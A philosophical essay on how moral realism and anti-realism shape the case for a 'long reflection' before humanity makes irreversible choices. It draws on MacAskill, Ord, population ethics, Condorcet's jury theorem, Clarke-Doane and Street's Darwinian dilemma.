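# Long reflection under moral realism and moral anti-realism

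## The long reflection, other forms of deep reflection, and two views of moral truth

The long reflection is a hypothetical period in which humanity, already safe from extinction, would debate what is of value for centuries or much longer before doing anything irreversible on a large scale. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord proposed the idea between 2018 and 2020. The acts they wanted to postpone include settling other star systems and any other step that would amount to lock-in, after which later generations could no longer change their civilisation's values or institutions.

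The idea belongs partly to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims are and whether any of them are true. Some philosophers think there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone values. On their view, a long debate about value is an inquiry that can reach the wrong answer even if everyone ends up content with it. Other philosophers think there are no such truths. For them, the debate may still be worth having, but it needs a different aim, most likely to work out what people would value if they knew more and had thought harder. A process that suits one of these aims may suit the other badly.

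### The original proposal

MacAskill gave an early account of the long reflection in an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*. Because people want very different futures, he looked for an intermediate goal that nearly all of them could accept. He suggested reducing the risk of extinction to almost nothing, acquiring far better technology and empirical knowledge than exist today, and then delaying space settlement while perhaps ten billion people worked for 10,000 years on the question of what is valuable. He compared this to a person thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career. As a proportion, 10,000 years out of a billion is closer to seven hours in a life of eighty years, which is still little time for such a large decision.

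MacAskill wanted the delay because people have made serious moral errors in the past. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces a passage in which he says that Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, but accepted slavery because he thought some people could not live well without it. If Aristotle could go so wrong, people today have probably gone wrong somewhere too. MacAskill added that anyone who takes this uncertainty seriously, and who thinks moral philosophy can make at least some progress, should want much more moral philosophy. His argument depends on calling Aristotle's view an error, which requires a standard to judge it by. Moral truths would provide that standard, so anyone who doesn't believe in them has to say what else does.

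MacAskill said little about how the debate would work. He wanted it to commit in advance only to things that look good under nearly any method of moral reasoning, such as greater intelligence and empathy, better knowledge of the world, more time and more cooperation. In a second interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018), he extended the period to perhaps a million years and conceded that events were very unlikely to go this way.

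Ord gave the idea its best-known statement in chapter 7 of *The Precipice* (2020), where the long reflection is the second of three stages. Humanity first reaches existential security, a condition in which the risk of extinction or an equally permanent disaster is low and stays low. It then reflects, and only afterwards sets about realising its potential. The reflection aims to reach a final answer to the question of which future would be best. *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blog post that reproduces the central passages, quotes Ord's description of that answer as either "the true answer (if truth is applicable to moral questions)" or, if there is no true answer, the one that people would converge on at the end of an ideal process of reflection. If even ideal reflection left people divided, the aim would be the fairest settlement between the remaining views, and a note to the passage discusses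 a deal that would divide the galaxies among them.

The hedge leaves open what the long reflection is for. A true answer would be true even if nobody ever reached it, whereas an answer that people would converge on has no standing apart from the process that leads them there. Ord wanted a proposal that works in both cases, and later writers have tended to favor one or the other. An essay on the website HumanProgress presents the long reflection as a refusal to give up "the search for moral truth", and compares moral philosophy today with physics before Newton. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, denies that the case for reflection depends on moral truth.

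### Four forms of deep reflection

Critics soon objected to the idea of a separate stage. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, summarises the objection. To remove nearly all risk of extinction, humanity would probably have to make the large and irreversible decisions that the reflection was supposed to inform, such as those about space settlement, global government and the enhancement of human minds. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker doubts that humanity could reach such a period or sustain it. According to *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact plan.

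Deep reflection, in the broad sense, is any thorough process by which humanity works out what future to aim for before it makes irreversible choices. The long reflection is one form of it. Some writers use the term more narrowly. Arel (2025), in *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?*, calls the best such process "optimal reflection" and keeps "deep reflection" for its last stage, in which people or machines directly examine everything that bears on the choice. The Bentham's Bulldog essay uses "deep reflection" for a successor to the long reflection that relies on AI and need not take long, since AI systems might do more thinking in a few years than humans could in a thousand.

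In the broad sense there are at least four forms:

- Slow collective debate, in which people argue the question out themselves during a long period of safety, as in the long reflection.
- Computed extrapolation, in which an AI system predicts what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better, as in Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).
- Delegation, in which people ask AI systems to find out what is right and then act on the reply.
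- Continuing reflection with no separate phase, in which institutions keep re-examining their aims while civilisation goes on developing, as in Owen Cotton-Barratt's "good reflective governance".

Extrapolation and delegation both leave the thinking to AI systems. In extrapolation, the system predicts what people would come to want, and its answer is wrong if they would not come to want that. In delegation, the system does moral philosophy itself and could reach an answer that no human would ever have reached. MacAskill, though sympathetic to the belief in moral truths, told the Future of Life Institute that simply instructing AI systems to work out what is right and do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do". He preferred that AI systems supply arguments and devise instructive new experiences while people continue to make the judgements, at least for a long time.

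### Moral realism and the kinds of anti-realism

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone values or would value, and moral anti-realism is the view that none are. Each term covers several positions, and the claim "slavery is wrong" illustrates how they differ.

| View | What it holds | "Slavery is wrong" on this view |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | Moral properties are natural properties, of the kind that observation can in principle detect. | The claim is true because slavery causes terrible suffering, and wrongness consists in facts like that. |
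| Non-naturalist realism | Moral properties are real, but no description in the terms of science captures them. | The claim is true because slavery has the further property of being wrong, which no list of its effects spells out. |
| Error theory | Moral claims try to state facts, and there are no such facts. | The claim is false, and so is the claim that slavery is morally right. |
| Expressivism | Moral claims express attitudes and do not describe anything. | The claim works much like the cry "Down with slavery!" |
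| Subjectivism | Moral claims are about what the speaker wants, or would want after some improvement. | The claim is true when the speaker's own values, or improved values, oppose slavery. |
| Constructivism | Moral truths are whatever comes out of a suitable process of reasoning from people's own standpoints. | The claim is true because no principle that permits slavery would survive the reasoning. |

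Idealising subjectivism is the form of subjectivism that matters most for deep reflection. It is the view that what is valuable for an agent is whatever an idealised version of that agent, with fuller knowledge and clearer reasoning, would value. A person's or group's extrapolated values are what they would value after a specified improvement of this kind.

A moral realist can hold that the satisfaction of people's desires is the only good thing. This view is still realist if its defender thinks it is true whether or not anybody endorses it. Realists deny that endorsement makes a moral theory correct.

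MacAskill does not commit to either view. In 2018 he gave error theory about a 50 per cent chance of being right. The alternative he most liked to defend was a robust realism on which goodness and badness are properties of conscious experience, so that a person in pain is directly aware of something bad. A standard objection to realism, which he credits to J. L. Mackie, is that such properties would be too strange to believe in. In reply, MacAskill imagines a robot scientist who has no experiences and finds the idea of consciousness just as strange. The robot would be wrong to reject consciousness, and people know this because they are conscious. The comparison will persuade someone to whom the badness of pain is as obvious as the pain itself. It was not obvious to his interviewer, Lucas Perry, who suggested that the apparent badness might be a fiction that evolved because it helps creatures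 survive. MacAskill thought this was a good argument, and it was part of his reason for putting half his confidence in error theory.

Reflection would also involve different work under each of these positions. If moral knowledge comes from experience, as on MacAskill's favoured view, then ten thousand years of argument among people with ordinary human feelings might leave out much of the evidence, and the reflectors would need new experiences as well as new arguments. Under subjectivism, they would study what they themselves want and what they would choose in circumstances they have never faced. Under constructivism as MacAskill describes it, they would work much as linguists do, collecting intuitions and looking for the system that fits them best.

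### Why anti-realism does not mean that anything goes

If there are no moral truths, it does not follow that one future is as good as another or that there is nothing to reflect about, though people often suppose so. "One future is as good as another" is itself a claim about value, and an error theorist has no more reason to accept it than to accept that slavery is wrong. People also keep their values when they give up realism. Someone who hates slavery and is then persuaded by Mackie that there are no moral truths still has the same motive for opposing it.

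Anti-realism also leaves room for error. A slaveholder may believe, falsely, that the people he owns hardly feel their captivity. He may apply a principle to his neighbours that he would never accept for himself, or he may never have listened to anyone he enslaved. More knowledge and better reasoning could change what he wants, and he might come to regard his earlier wants as mistaken. *For A Deep Reflection* similarly argues that a person who wanted to fill the universe with beauty would do well to think carefully first, whether or not beauty is objective. That seems right, but this person already has a taste to go by. Anti-realists face a harder problem when the taste itself is in question.

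MacAskill worries that many educated people in the West treat "what do people want?" and "what ought we to do?" as the same question. He points out that a society that did this a few centuries ago would have asked only what white men wanted. This is a strong argument against judging what is right by the present wishes of whoever holds power. It is much weaker against idealising subjectivism, whose defenders can reply that those men were ignorant and biased, and that the people they enslaved had values of their own.

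Idealising subjectivists cannot rule out in advance that a slaveholder could learn every relevant fact, reason without error, vividly imagine what his captives go through, and still want to keep them. They have to accept that slavery would then be valuable for him. Other people may have excellent grounds, in their own values, for stopping him, but on the subjectivists' view nobody can truthfully tell him that he has overlooked something. Realists can tell him that, and many people want realism to be true mainly because of this case.

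### Finding a target and defining one

Some notation makes the difference precise. A reflection procedure R fully specifies who reflects, with what information and help, in what order, and when they stop. If someone starts with values *s*, the procedure leads to the endpoint R(*s*).

For a realist, there is also a moral truth T that does not depend on *s* or R. Reflection is an attempt to find T, so the endpoint R(*s*) is evidence about T, and a procedure is judged by how close its endpoint comes to T. An idealising subjectivist thinks the endpoint of the right procedure is what makes a moral answer correct, and that there is no independent T for it to match. The question is then which R has the authority to define the correct answer.

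For a realist, the ideal procedure is roughly like a criminal trial. The jury's verdict is evidence about whether the defendant did it, and even a flawless trial can convict an innocent person. For a subjectivist, the procedure is more like an election. The votes make somebody the winner, so it would be odd to say that the candidate who won a flawless election wasn't really elected. Officials can still miscount the votes, and a subjectivist can likewise say that an actual debate was hasty or rigged and so reached a different conclusion than the ideal procedure would have. But only the realist can say that the ideal procedure itself reached the wrong conclusion.

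Suppose Marta and Joel disagree about how much preventing suffering matters compared with everything else a future might contain, and that a number between 0 and 1 can express each person's view. Marta starts at 0.9 and Joel at 0.2. They then learn the same facts, hear the same arguments and have the same new experiences. Marta ends at 0.8 and Joel at 0.4.

If realism is true and T is 0.5, both are still wrong, Marta by 0.3 and Joel by 0.1. Neither can tell this from the result, because neither knows T. But they can see that the gap between them has shrunk from 0.7 to 0.4. That is some evidence that the procedure responds to something besides their starting points, though it could be responding to a bias of its own as easily as to the truth. They can also see that at least one of them is mistaken, because they still disagree. MacAskill reasons along these lines. If there is a correct moral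 view, he would hope for well-informed people with vast amounts of time to converge on it, and if they did not, he would grow more suspicious of the idea that there is one.

If idealising subjectivism is true and this procedure is the right one, 0.8 is correct for Marta and 0.4 is correct for Joel, so neither is mistaken. They still have a practical problem, because they share a universe and want different things from it. Bargaining might solve that problem even if further inquiry does not.

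Suppose Marta goes through a second procedure, which differs from the first only in the order of the arguments she hears, and ends at 0.6. For the realist, the second procedure worked better this time because it brought her within 0.1 of the truth. The subjectivist has two endpoints and needs a reason to treat one of them as Marta's real values. That reason can't be that one endpoint is closer to the truth about what is valuable for her, because the choice of procedure is supposed to determine that truth.

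The other anti-realists face versions of the same difficulty. Constructivists also let a procedure define the answer, but many hope for one that binds everybody, so that Marta and Joel would have to reach the same endpoint. Error theorists think that no endpoint is correct, but they may still follow R(*s*) because they care about what they would care about on reflection. An expressivist who says that a procedure has authority expresses a readiness to defer to it.

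Ord's hedge looks less simple in these terms. His first hope is T, his second is an R(*s*) that is the same for everyone, and his last resort is a settlement among endpoints that differ. The difficulty is defining "ideal". If there is a T, an ideal process can simply be one that reliably leads to it. Without T, "ideal" has to be defined some other way, and any definition favours some people over others. *Reading List Preview* raises the related worry that a procedure that counts only the conclusions of people who reflect a great deal leaves out the values of those who do not. A realist can answer that reflective people are more likely to be right, but a subjectivist has to give a different answer before the reflection begins.

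## The argument for a long reflection if there are moral truths

Suppose that moral realism is true and that the moral truth T covers which futures are good. Humanity does not know T, and its next large decisions may be permanent, so it seems to follow that humanity should find T first. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. There are moral truths independent of anyone's values.
2. If humanity acted on a false moral view, it would lose much of the value the future could have.
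3. Reflection makes people more likely to hold true moral views.
4. An extended, collective and open process of reflection does this better than a short, private or closed one.
5. People would act on what they found.

So humanity should reflect at length, collectively and openly, before it makes irreversible choices.

The conclusion also assumes that the delay would do less harm than the mistakes it prevents. Whether reflection leads towards moral truth is a large, separate question, and the other premises are worth examining on the assumption that it does. Premises 1 to 3 together support some kind of reflection. Only premise 4 supports the long reflection over a committee of experts or a well-built machine, and it has little to do with realism.

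### Moral truths of the right kind

Moral realism does not guarantee that a long reflection could discover which futures are better than others. A realist might think that moral truths concern only how people ought to treat one another, and that none of them rank possible futures. In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) accepts that his subject would hold little interest for someone with that view. But he suspects that any plausible version of the view needs a substitute for "better", because without one its defenders could not say that a future with a trillion tortured people is worse than one with a billion somewhat unhappy people.

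The ranking might also have gaps, where two futures are so different that neither is better and they are not equally good. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume there are no such gaps, and admit that this is a very substantive assumption. If gaps are common, T may contain no answer to the questions that divide people most, in which case a long reflection would not find one even if it lasted a million years.

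A different worry is that realism may be too easy to establish. Timothy Williamson's *Good as Usual* (2025) argues that realism follows from ordinary metaphysics. On his view, evaluative words pick out properties much as other general words do, and many claims that use them are true whatever anyone thinks. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), Justin Clarke-Doane agrees that this sort of realism is easy to establish, but doubts that it gives realists everything they have wanted.

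His doubt starts from an argument by Sharon Street. Another community might use its word "good" for a different property, and Street sees no standard beyond the two communities' attitudes that makes either usage correct. Williamson replies that both communities may still be stating mind-independent truths, which seems correct. But then humanity has T, and the other community has a rival, T*, that it would reach through equally careful reflection. This makes premise 1 easier to accept but less useful. Anyone who wants to use T to decide what happens to the galaxies needs T to have an authority that T* lacks. The same problem arises again with premise 5.

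### What a moral error would cost

*For A Deep Reflection* asks what would have happened if people had settled space earlier. A few centuries ago they might have taken slavery with them, and sixty years ago they might have taken segregation. Today they might take factory farming. The examples are persuasive because most readers already agree that slavery and segregation were wrong. Premise 2 also has to cover questions on which careful people still disagree. One clear example comes from population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes.

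In a hypothetical World A, 10 billion people each have a lifetime welfare of 80. In World B, 10 trillion people each have a welfare of 1, where 0 marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's welfare. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only to the extent that its welfare exceeds some threshold, and a life below the threshold subtracts value. For N people who each have welfare *w*, and a threshold *c*, the value is N × (*w* − *c*). The total view sets *c* to 0.

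| World | People | Welfare of each | Value on the total view | Value with a threshold of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion | 80 | 800 billion | 750 billion |
| B | 10 trillion | 1 | 10 trillion | −40 trillion |

If the total view is true and humanity builds A, it achieves 8 per cent of the value it could have had. If the critical-level view is true and humanity builds B, the result is worse than an empty universe. Protest would not reveal either mistake, because the inhabitants of B would be glad to be alive and the people whom A leaves out would never exist.

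The reflectors would also need a precise answer. On a scale where a very good life scores 80, A and B are equally good when 80 − *c* = 1,000 × (1 − *c*), which gives a critical level *c* of about 0.92. B is better below that level, and A is better above it. Two critical-level theorists who disagreed only about whether the critical level is 0.5 or 1.5 would therefore want opposite futures.

The size of the loss depends on which other worlds are possible. A world C with 100 billion people at welfare 80 would be worth 8 trillion on the total view, four-fifths as much as B, and 7.5 trillion with the threshold at 5, ten times as much as A. If humanity could build C, it could do well on both views without deciding between them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such compromises to be rare at the scale of a whole civilisation, because they think the best use of resources on any given view is far better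 than nearly all the others. Part of their evidence is a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak evidence about what galaxies could contain, but their more general point, that an advanced civilisation could do an enormous number of different things with its resources, doesn't depend on it.

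Critics of premise 2 can reply that most good futures are nearly as good as the best. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are free and wonderfully happy, war is over, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. Many people would call that world close to ideal and would not mind much which theory of value turned out to be true. If it is also close to ideal according to T, then a moral error that still results in such a world loses little value.

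To make the disagreement precise, the two authors use gambles to define value. Extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1. A future scores *p* if it is exactly as good as a gamble that offers the best future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. They call a moral view "fussy" if, of the futures that might come about without anyone aiming for the best one, few score above 0.5, and "easygoing" if many do. Premise 2 then amounts to the claim that the true view is fussy. The authors acknowledge the uncomfortable consequence that, on a fussy view, a 60 per cent chance of a near-perfect future with a 40 per cent chance of extinction can be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

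They nevertheless give two arguments for fussiness. One is that the goods in a future may multiply. Suppose a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six things that matter, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. The product is about 0.02, so the one low score removes nearly all the possible value. Individual lives can be a little like this, since severe depression can spoil a life that is otherwise going well. If the goods add up instead, the same future keeps about 78 per cent of the possible value, which is the average of its scores. They offer the multiplying model only as an illustration.

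The other argument considers the forms a theory of value could take. If value grows in proportion to resources, a flawless civilisation confined to the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. An easygoing view therefore needs a ceiling on value. But if the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, humanity's share of the total is tiny. Over such a small range, even a curve that flattens out is almost a straight line, so the view becomes fussy again.

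The ceiling could instead apply to the difference humanity makes, and be low enough that a common-sense utopia around one star reaches at least half of it. Whether this view is easygoing depends on how it combines good and bad things. If it counts them separately, each with its own ceiling, a civilisation that fills 10²² stars with good things and one star with bad things loses half the achievable value. If it subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, it is easygoing, but it also implies that adding one happy solar system to a million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by happiness elsewhere, would turn a worthless future into a mostly great one.

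MacAskill and Moorhouse find that last result too strange to accept and conclude that the true view is probably fussy. Someone who finds the gamble with extinction even stranger could argue in the other direction. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, an exchange on the EA Forum, cautions that the present world with all its harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of the best future's value and still not be barren or hollow.

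Uncertainty about which view is true does not settle the matter either. In one example, a person divides her confidence equally between three utilitarian views on which a common-sense utopia scores 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8. The average is 0.53, which counts as mostly great. But this average treats the distance from extinction to the best future as equally important on all three views. That method implies that when astronomers in the 1920s found that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought, the view on which value has no upper limit should have lost nearly all its influence over choices whose effects had not changed. The methods that the authors find more plausible give more weight to the view that scores the utopia at 0.0001.

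The easygoing reply weakens premise 2, but it is a poor reason to skip reflection, because it is itself a moral claim and a realist who accepts it without inquiry may be wrong. A long inquiry wastes some time if T is easygoing, but settling for a pleasant world when T is fussy could forfeit most of what was possible, and nobody in that world would notice.

### Whether everyone has to take part

The mathematical case for having many inquirers goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each person, judging independently, has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the right one. The majority in a group of three is right about 65 per cent of the time, in a group of eleven about 75 per cent, and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent. This result depends on people being right more often than not and judging independently.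 If each person is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is almost always wrong. And if a thousand people all take their views from the same teacher, their agreement carries little more weight than the teacher's opinion.

Unlike voting, open criticism lets one person who finds a flaw in an argument show it to everyone else, so a single good objection may outweigh a large majority. A closed group may not include the person who would have found the flaw. But Condorcet's reasoning assumes that people judge independently, and people who argue with one another for centuries will come to share assumptions. A long reflection would probably do better with many separate communities that compare results than with one continuous conversation.

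*Reading List Preview* gives another reason to involve many people, which is that moral evidence may be scattered among them. It asks how anyone could know that a Stone Age tribe had the wrong worldview without talking to its members and learning to see things as they did. It even asks whether a long reflection might have to revive extinct cultures and found new ones. That suggestion is extreme, but the underlying thought is reasonable. If part of the evidence about how to live comes from experiencing different ways of life, no small group has all of it.

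A related reason for the reflection to be long is that moral errors can take generations to recognize. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the wrongness of slavery and of the subjugation of women was often not obvious at the time, even to the victims. People who grow up under different social arrangements can sometimes see what their ancestors missed.

None of this shows that everyone has to take part. If T is true no matter who finds it, one reliable inquirer is as good as a crowd. On Condorcet's assumptions, one expert who is right 90 per cent of the time does about as well as 41 people who are each right 60 per cent of the time, and better than any smaller group of them. Realism is compatible with a long reflection conducted by twelve philosophers, or by one AI system. Ord compares the long reflection to the Renaissance, and the blogger notes that most people alive then had no part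 in it.

A surprising number of people who read MacAskill and Moorhouse's drafts held an extreme version of this view. They believed that even a global dictatorship would have a good chance of producing a mostly great future, because under the right conditions the dictator would work out what is valuable, come to want it and bring it about. They may be far too hopeful about dictators, but their view is compatible with realism, so a realist needs a further argument to defend wide participation.

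**Error correction.** People who want to rely on one good inquirer would struggle to tell which inquirer is good. They can't check a candidate's answers against T, because T is what they are looking for. They can only examine the arguments and test the candidate on questions whose answers already seem clear, and people with different blind spots will do this better than people who share them. Realists therefore have a reason to share MacAskill's reluctance to hand moral questions to AI systems outright, though in an interview passage that MichaelA reproduces, he allows that people might transfer the decisions gradually.

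Error correction requires a process open to critics, but the process need not include everybody. The need for error correction also shrinks as evidence grows that some inquirer is reliable. Inclusion also has limits as a way of catching mistakes. Past societies corrected many of their wrongs because the people they had wronged organised, protested and went on strike. Chickens cannot do that, and engineers could design digital minds that never complain. Even if every living person had a voice in a debate about whether to create the trillions of possible people in world B, those possible people would have none.

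**Legitimacy.** A group could know T and still have no right to impose it, just as a doctor who is correct about the best treatment still needs the patient's consent. Legitimacy concerns who may decide, so a small body could conduct the inquiry if the public could accept or reject the result, though the public might then reject the truth. MacAskill considered something similar when he imagined giving each of ten billion people an equal share of the universe and letting them trade. He thought the outcome would be pretty good, but he recognized that if there is a correct answer, a lot of people might fail to find it. If only one person in ten found T, nine-tenths of the universe would initially belong to people who had not.

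**A moral truth about participation.** T might include the claim that people ought to have a say in choosing their common future, or that a future is better because they chose it. A closed process would then be morally wrong, or would produce a less good future, even if it got everything else right. Of the three additions, only this one makes participation part of what a realist is trying to get right. But it is a disputed moral claim of the kind the reflection is supposed to investigate, and the people designing the process would have to rely on it before the inquiry began. MacAskill leaves open whether a great future requires a just or legitimate process for its own sake.

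Some assumption about this is unavoidable, because any process has to include some people and leave out others. Including everyone at first seems safer, because a society can hand the work to experts later, but people left out of a permanent decision cannot join it afterwards. This prudential reason would hold whether or not participation has moral importance of its own.

### From knowing a moral truth to acting on it

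Suppose the reflectors conclude, correctly, that the total view is true and that humanity ought to build world B. They would still have to build it, and many of them would probably find the prospect repellent.

On one optimistic view, they would overcome this. *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, an online post listing positions its writer thinks may be true, begins with the possibility that there are facts about what to prefer. On this view, species that build intergalactic civilisations tend to discover these facts and so end up with similar preferences. If this is right, premise 5 needs no separate defence, because anyone who found T would come to want what it recommends.

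Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs necessarily motivate people. Internalists hold that they do, so anyone who sincerely believes stealing is wrong is at least somewhat more averse to stealing. Externalists hold that someone could believe this and be no less inclined to steal. If externalists are right, premise 5 could be false. People often come to believe that they ought to give money to charity and then do not give any.

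MacAskill and Moorhouse see a problem with internalism, which seems the natural defence of the premise. People may prefer not to learn a moral truth if believing it would move them to act against their own interests. Reluctance to hear lectures about charity may be a mild case of this. Even a population that acted on every moral truth it accepted might therefore avoid accepting those that went against its interests. The motivation that internalists say comes with moral belief can also be too weak to overcome other desires.

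Clarke-Doane raises a different difficulty, which would remain even if people's motives always followed their moral beliefs. He asks whether knowing what one ought to do settles what to do. Suppose it is a fact that one ought to kill one person to save five. There is also another property, which he calls ought-twin after a thought experiment about a "Moral Twin Earth", and it is equally a fact that one ought-twin not to kill the one. Someone who knew all the facts of both kinds would still have to decide which to follow. The fact that one ought to do what one ought to do doesn't settle the choice, because one also ought-twin to do what one ought-twin to do.

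For the two population theories, suppose "better" refers to the ranking by total welfare and "better-twin" to the ranking with a threshold of 5. Two communities could agree that B is better and that A is better-twin, with neither mistaken about the facts. The rivalry between T and T* becomes a practical problem because the communities share one universe and must decide what to build in it.

Clarke-Doane considers four replies on Williamson's behalf and rejects them all:

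- A realist may point out that people can know what they ought to do without being moved to do it. He answers that his question is about deliberation, and that it would stay open for someone who had no trouble with motivation.
- Perhaps the property behind "ought" is more natural than its twin, in the sense that it marks a deeper division in reality. If naturalness is a purely descriptive matter, it has no bearing on what to do. He borrows an example from Matti Eklund: one community's word "tasty" might happen to track a chemical element, and this would not give that community better taste in food. If naturalness is itself an evaluative matter, it has a twin of its own.
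- There may be no twin properties at all. Even so, people could ask whether to guide their behaviour by the properties that do exist. He quotes Simon Blackburn: "For any fact, there is a question of what to do about it".
- To know that one ought to do something may simply be to have settled on doing it. But if "settling" is one more factual relation, it too has a twin. If it is a commitment, then a commitment closes the question and knowledge does not.

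Denying that there are twin properties seems the most promising of these replies for a realist. The realist would have to give up Williamson's generous view of which properties exist, but there would then be no rival ranking to follow instead, and Blackburn's question would be one that a person could ask about any reason. Still, the last reply shows that premise 5 requires the reflectors to be already committed to doing what they find they ought to do, and realism does not supply that commitment. This need not defeat the argument, since many people may have the commitment and others could adopt it before the inquiry starts. But the truth of T would not be enough to give a long reflection its practical point.

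Clarke-Doane suspects that knowledge of moral facts may not be necessary for deciding well. To help a drowning child, a person needs to know that the child is drowning and that help is possible, but not that helping would be good. Philosophers have accused people who check this of having "one thought too many". This is convincing for rescues but less so for a choice between A and B, where someone can know how many people each world contains and how well their lives go and still have no idea what to do. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if the best futures are a narrow target, hitting it would take luck unless some people wanted to do what is best, whatever that turned out to be.

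Wanting this to some degree may not be enough to control what a civilisation does. *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* also describes a case in which most intelligent beings have a part of the mind that can discover moral facts and be motivated by them, but that part shares control with other parts. Such beings eventually settle on compromise values that are partly moral and shared, and partly their own. Premise 5 would then be only partly true, because they might build B on some of the stars and use the rest for purposes that T does not recommend. On a fussy view, that would be a serious loss.

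People who rely on the premise also have to ask who will be in charge. MichaelA's collection includes an argument by Lukas Gloor against the view that we can leave moral philosophy to future generations because they will know better and act accordingly. Gloor is discussing moral views that prioritize preventing suffering. He argues that if our descendants reflect carefully and would change course when they reach an unwelcome conclusion, most of the bad futures will already have been averted. He expects most of the suffering to occur in futures where events pass a point of no return before such people gain control.

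## Whether reflection would lead people to moral truths

The realist case for a long reflection depends heavily on its third premise, that reflection makes people more likely to hold true moral views. Nobody can test this premise by comparing people's conclusions with T, because nobody knows what T is. Realists therefore have to explain how the methods people use to think about morality could lead them to truths that don't depend on their thinking.

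### Reflective equilibrium

The most common method is reflective equilibrium, which the philosopher John Rawls made famous in 1971. A person starts with her existing moral judgements, both particular and general, and discards any she has an obvious reason to distrust. *Reflective Equilibrium*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, gives as examples judgements that are unstable over time, that she has little confidence in, or that she formed while distraught. She then looks for principles that would explain the rest. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she revises whichever seems less credible, and she continues until her principles and judgements all agree.

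If she stops there, she has reached what *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* calls a narrow equilibrium. By Rawls's more demanding standard, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, she reaches a wide equilibrium only if she also considers every set of principles she might plausibly adopt and the philosophical arguments for each. Nobody has time to do this alone, which is one reason to want a reflection that lasts for many lifetimes.

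The two worlds from population ethics illustrate the method and the main objection to it. World A has 10 billion people with a welfare of 80, and World B has 10 trillion people with a welfare of 1. Suppose Priya and Tom both initially believe that A is better than B and that adding people who are glad to be alive never makes a world worse. The total view fits the second belief but implies that B is better. A critical-level view with a threshold of 5 fits the first belief but implies that adding a billion people with a welfare of 3 lowers the value of a world by 2 billion. Priya finds this absurd, so she accepts the total view and changes her mind about A and B. Tom is more confident in his belief about A and B, so he accepts the critical-level view.

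Priya and Tom have each brought their own principles and judgements into agreement, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning. But they disagree about which world is better, so if realism is true, at least one of them is wrong. Reaching equilibrium therefore doesn't guarantee reaching the truth. Defenders of reflective equilibrium often accept this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they offer it as an account of when people are justified in their beliefs, not of what makes those beliefs true. T. M. Scanlon, a prominent defender, thinks that someone who meets a person with a different equilibrium must ask why they diverged. That is sensible, but Priya and Tom already know that they diverged because they had different degrees of confidence in the same two beliefs. They would need some further reason to think that one of them had the right degrees.

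### Street's Darwinian dilemma

If people's starting judgements were mostly accurate, reflection might only have to remove a few errors. The philosopher Sharon Street has argued that realists have no right to expect this. In outline, the argument of Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, has four premises:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
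2. Either this influence has some relation to the moral truths that realists believe in, or it has none.
3. If it has none, most of people's moral judgements are probably wrong.
4. If there is a relation, it must be that selection favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths, and this is a poor scientific explanation.

So realists have to accept either a general scepticism about morality or bad science.

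As an example of premise 1, parents who cared about their children's survival left more descendants than parents who did not, so unsurprisingly nearly everyone now thinks people ought to look after their children. For premise 3, Street imagines someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat could reach Bermuda, but only by luck. Premise 4 concerns two explanations of why people think they should feed their children. One is that they really should, and that recognizing this truth helped our ancestors. The other is that people who thought so fed their children, who then survived. The second explanation works equally well whether or not there are any moral truths, so moral truths seem unnecessary to explain the belief.

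Anti-realists avoid the dilemma because they think what is valuable depends on what people value, or would value. Their view doesn't require evolution to have led people towards moral truths that existed beforehand.

Realists might hope that reflection has since corrected the errors that evolution left. Street replies that people can assess a moral judgement only by using other moral judgements. If all of these come from the same unreliable source, she writes, this is like "sorting through contaminated materials with contaminated tools". Priya and Tom did this when they gave up one inherited belief because they felt surer of another.

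A few realists reject premise 4. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) argues that selection could have favoured an ability to track moral facts, and that the three main objections to this idea fail. A more popular reply is a third-factor account, which denies that moral truths had to influence evolution. In the best-known version, given by David Enoch in 2010, the third factor is survival, which he assumes is at least somewhat good. Selection favoured moral beliefs that helped people to survive, such as the belief that they ought to care for their children. If survival is good, beliefs that promote it will often be true, so moral beliefs and moral truths will tend to match even though neither caused the other.

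Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, makes a similar reply that relies on the value of pleasure instead of survival. If pleasure is usually good, then evolution led people towards some evaluative truths, because it made them enjoy certain things and think those things good. If it is not, then people are badly mistaken about value, and a realist should be willing to say so. He thinks the dilemma gives realists no new reason to worry in either case.

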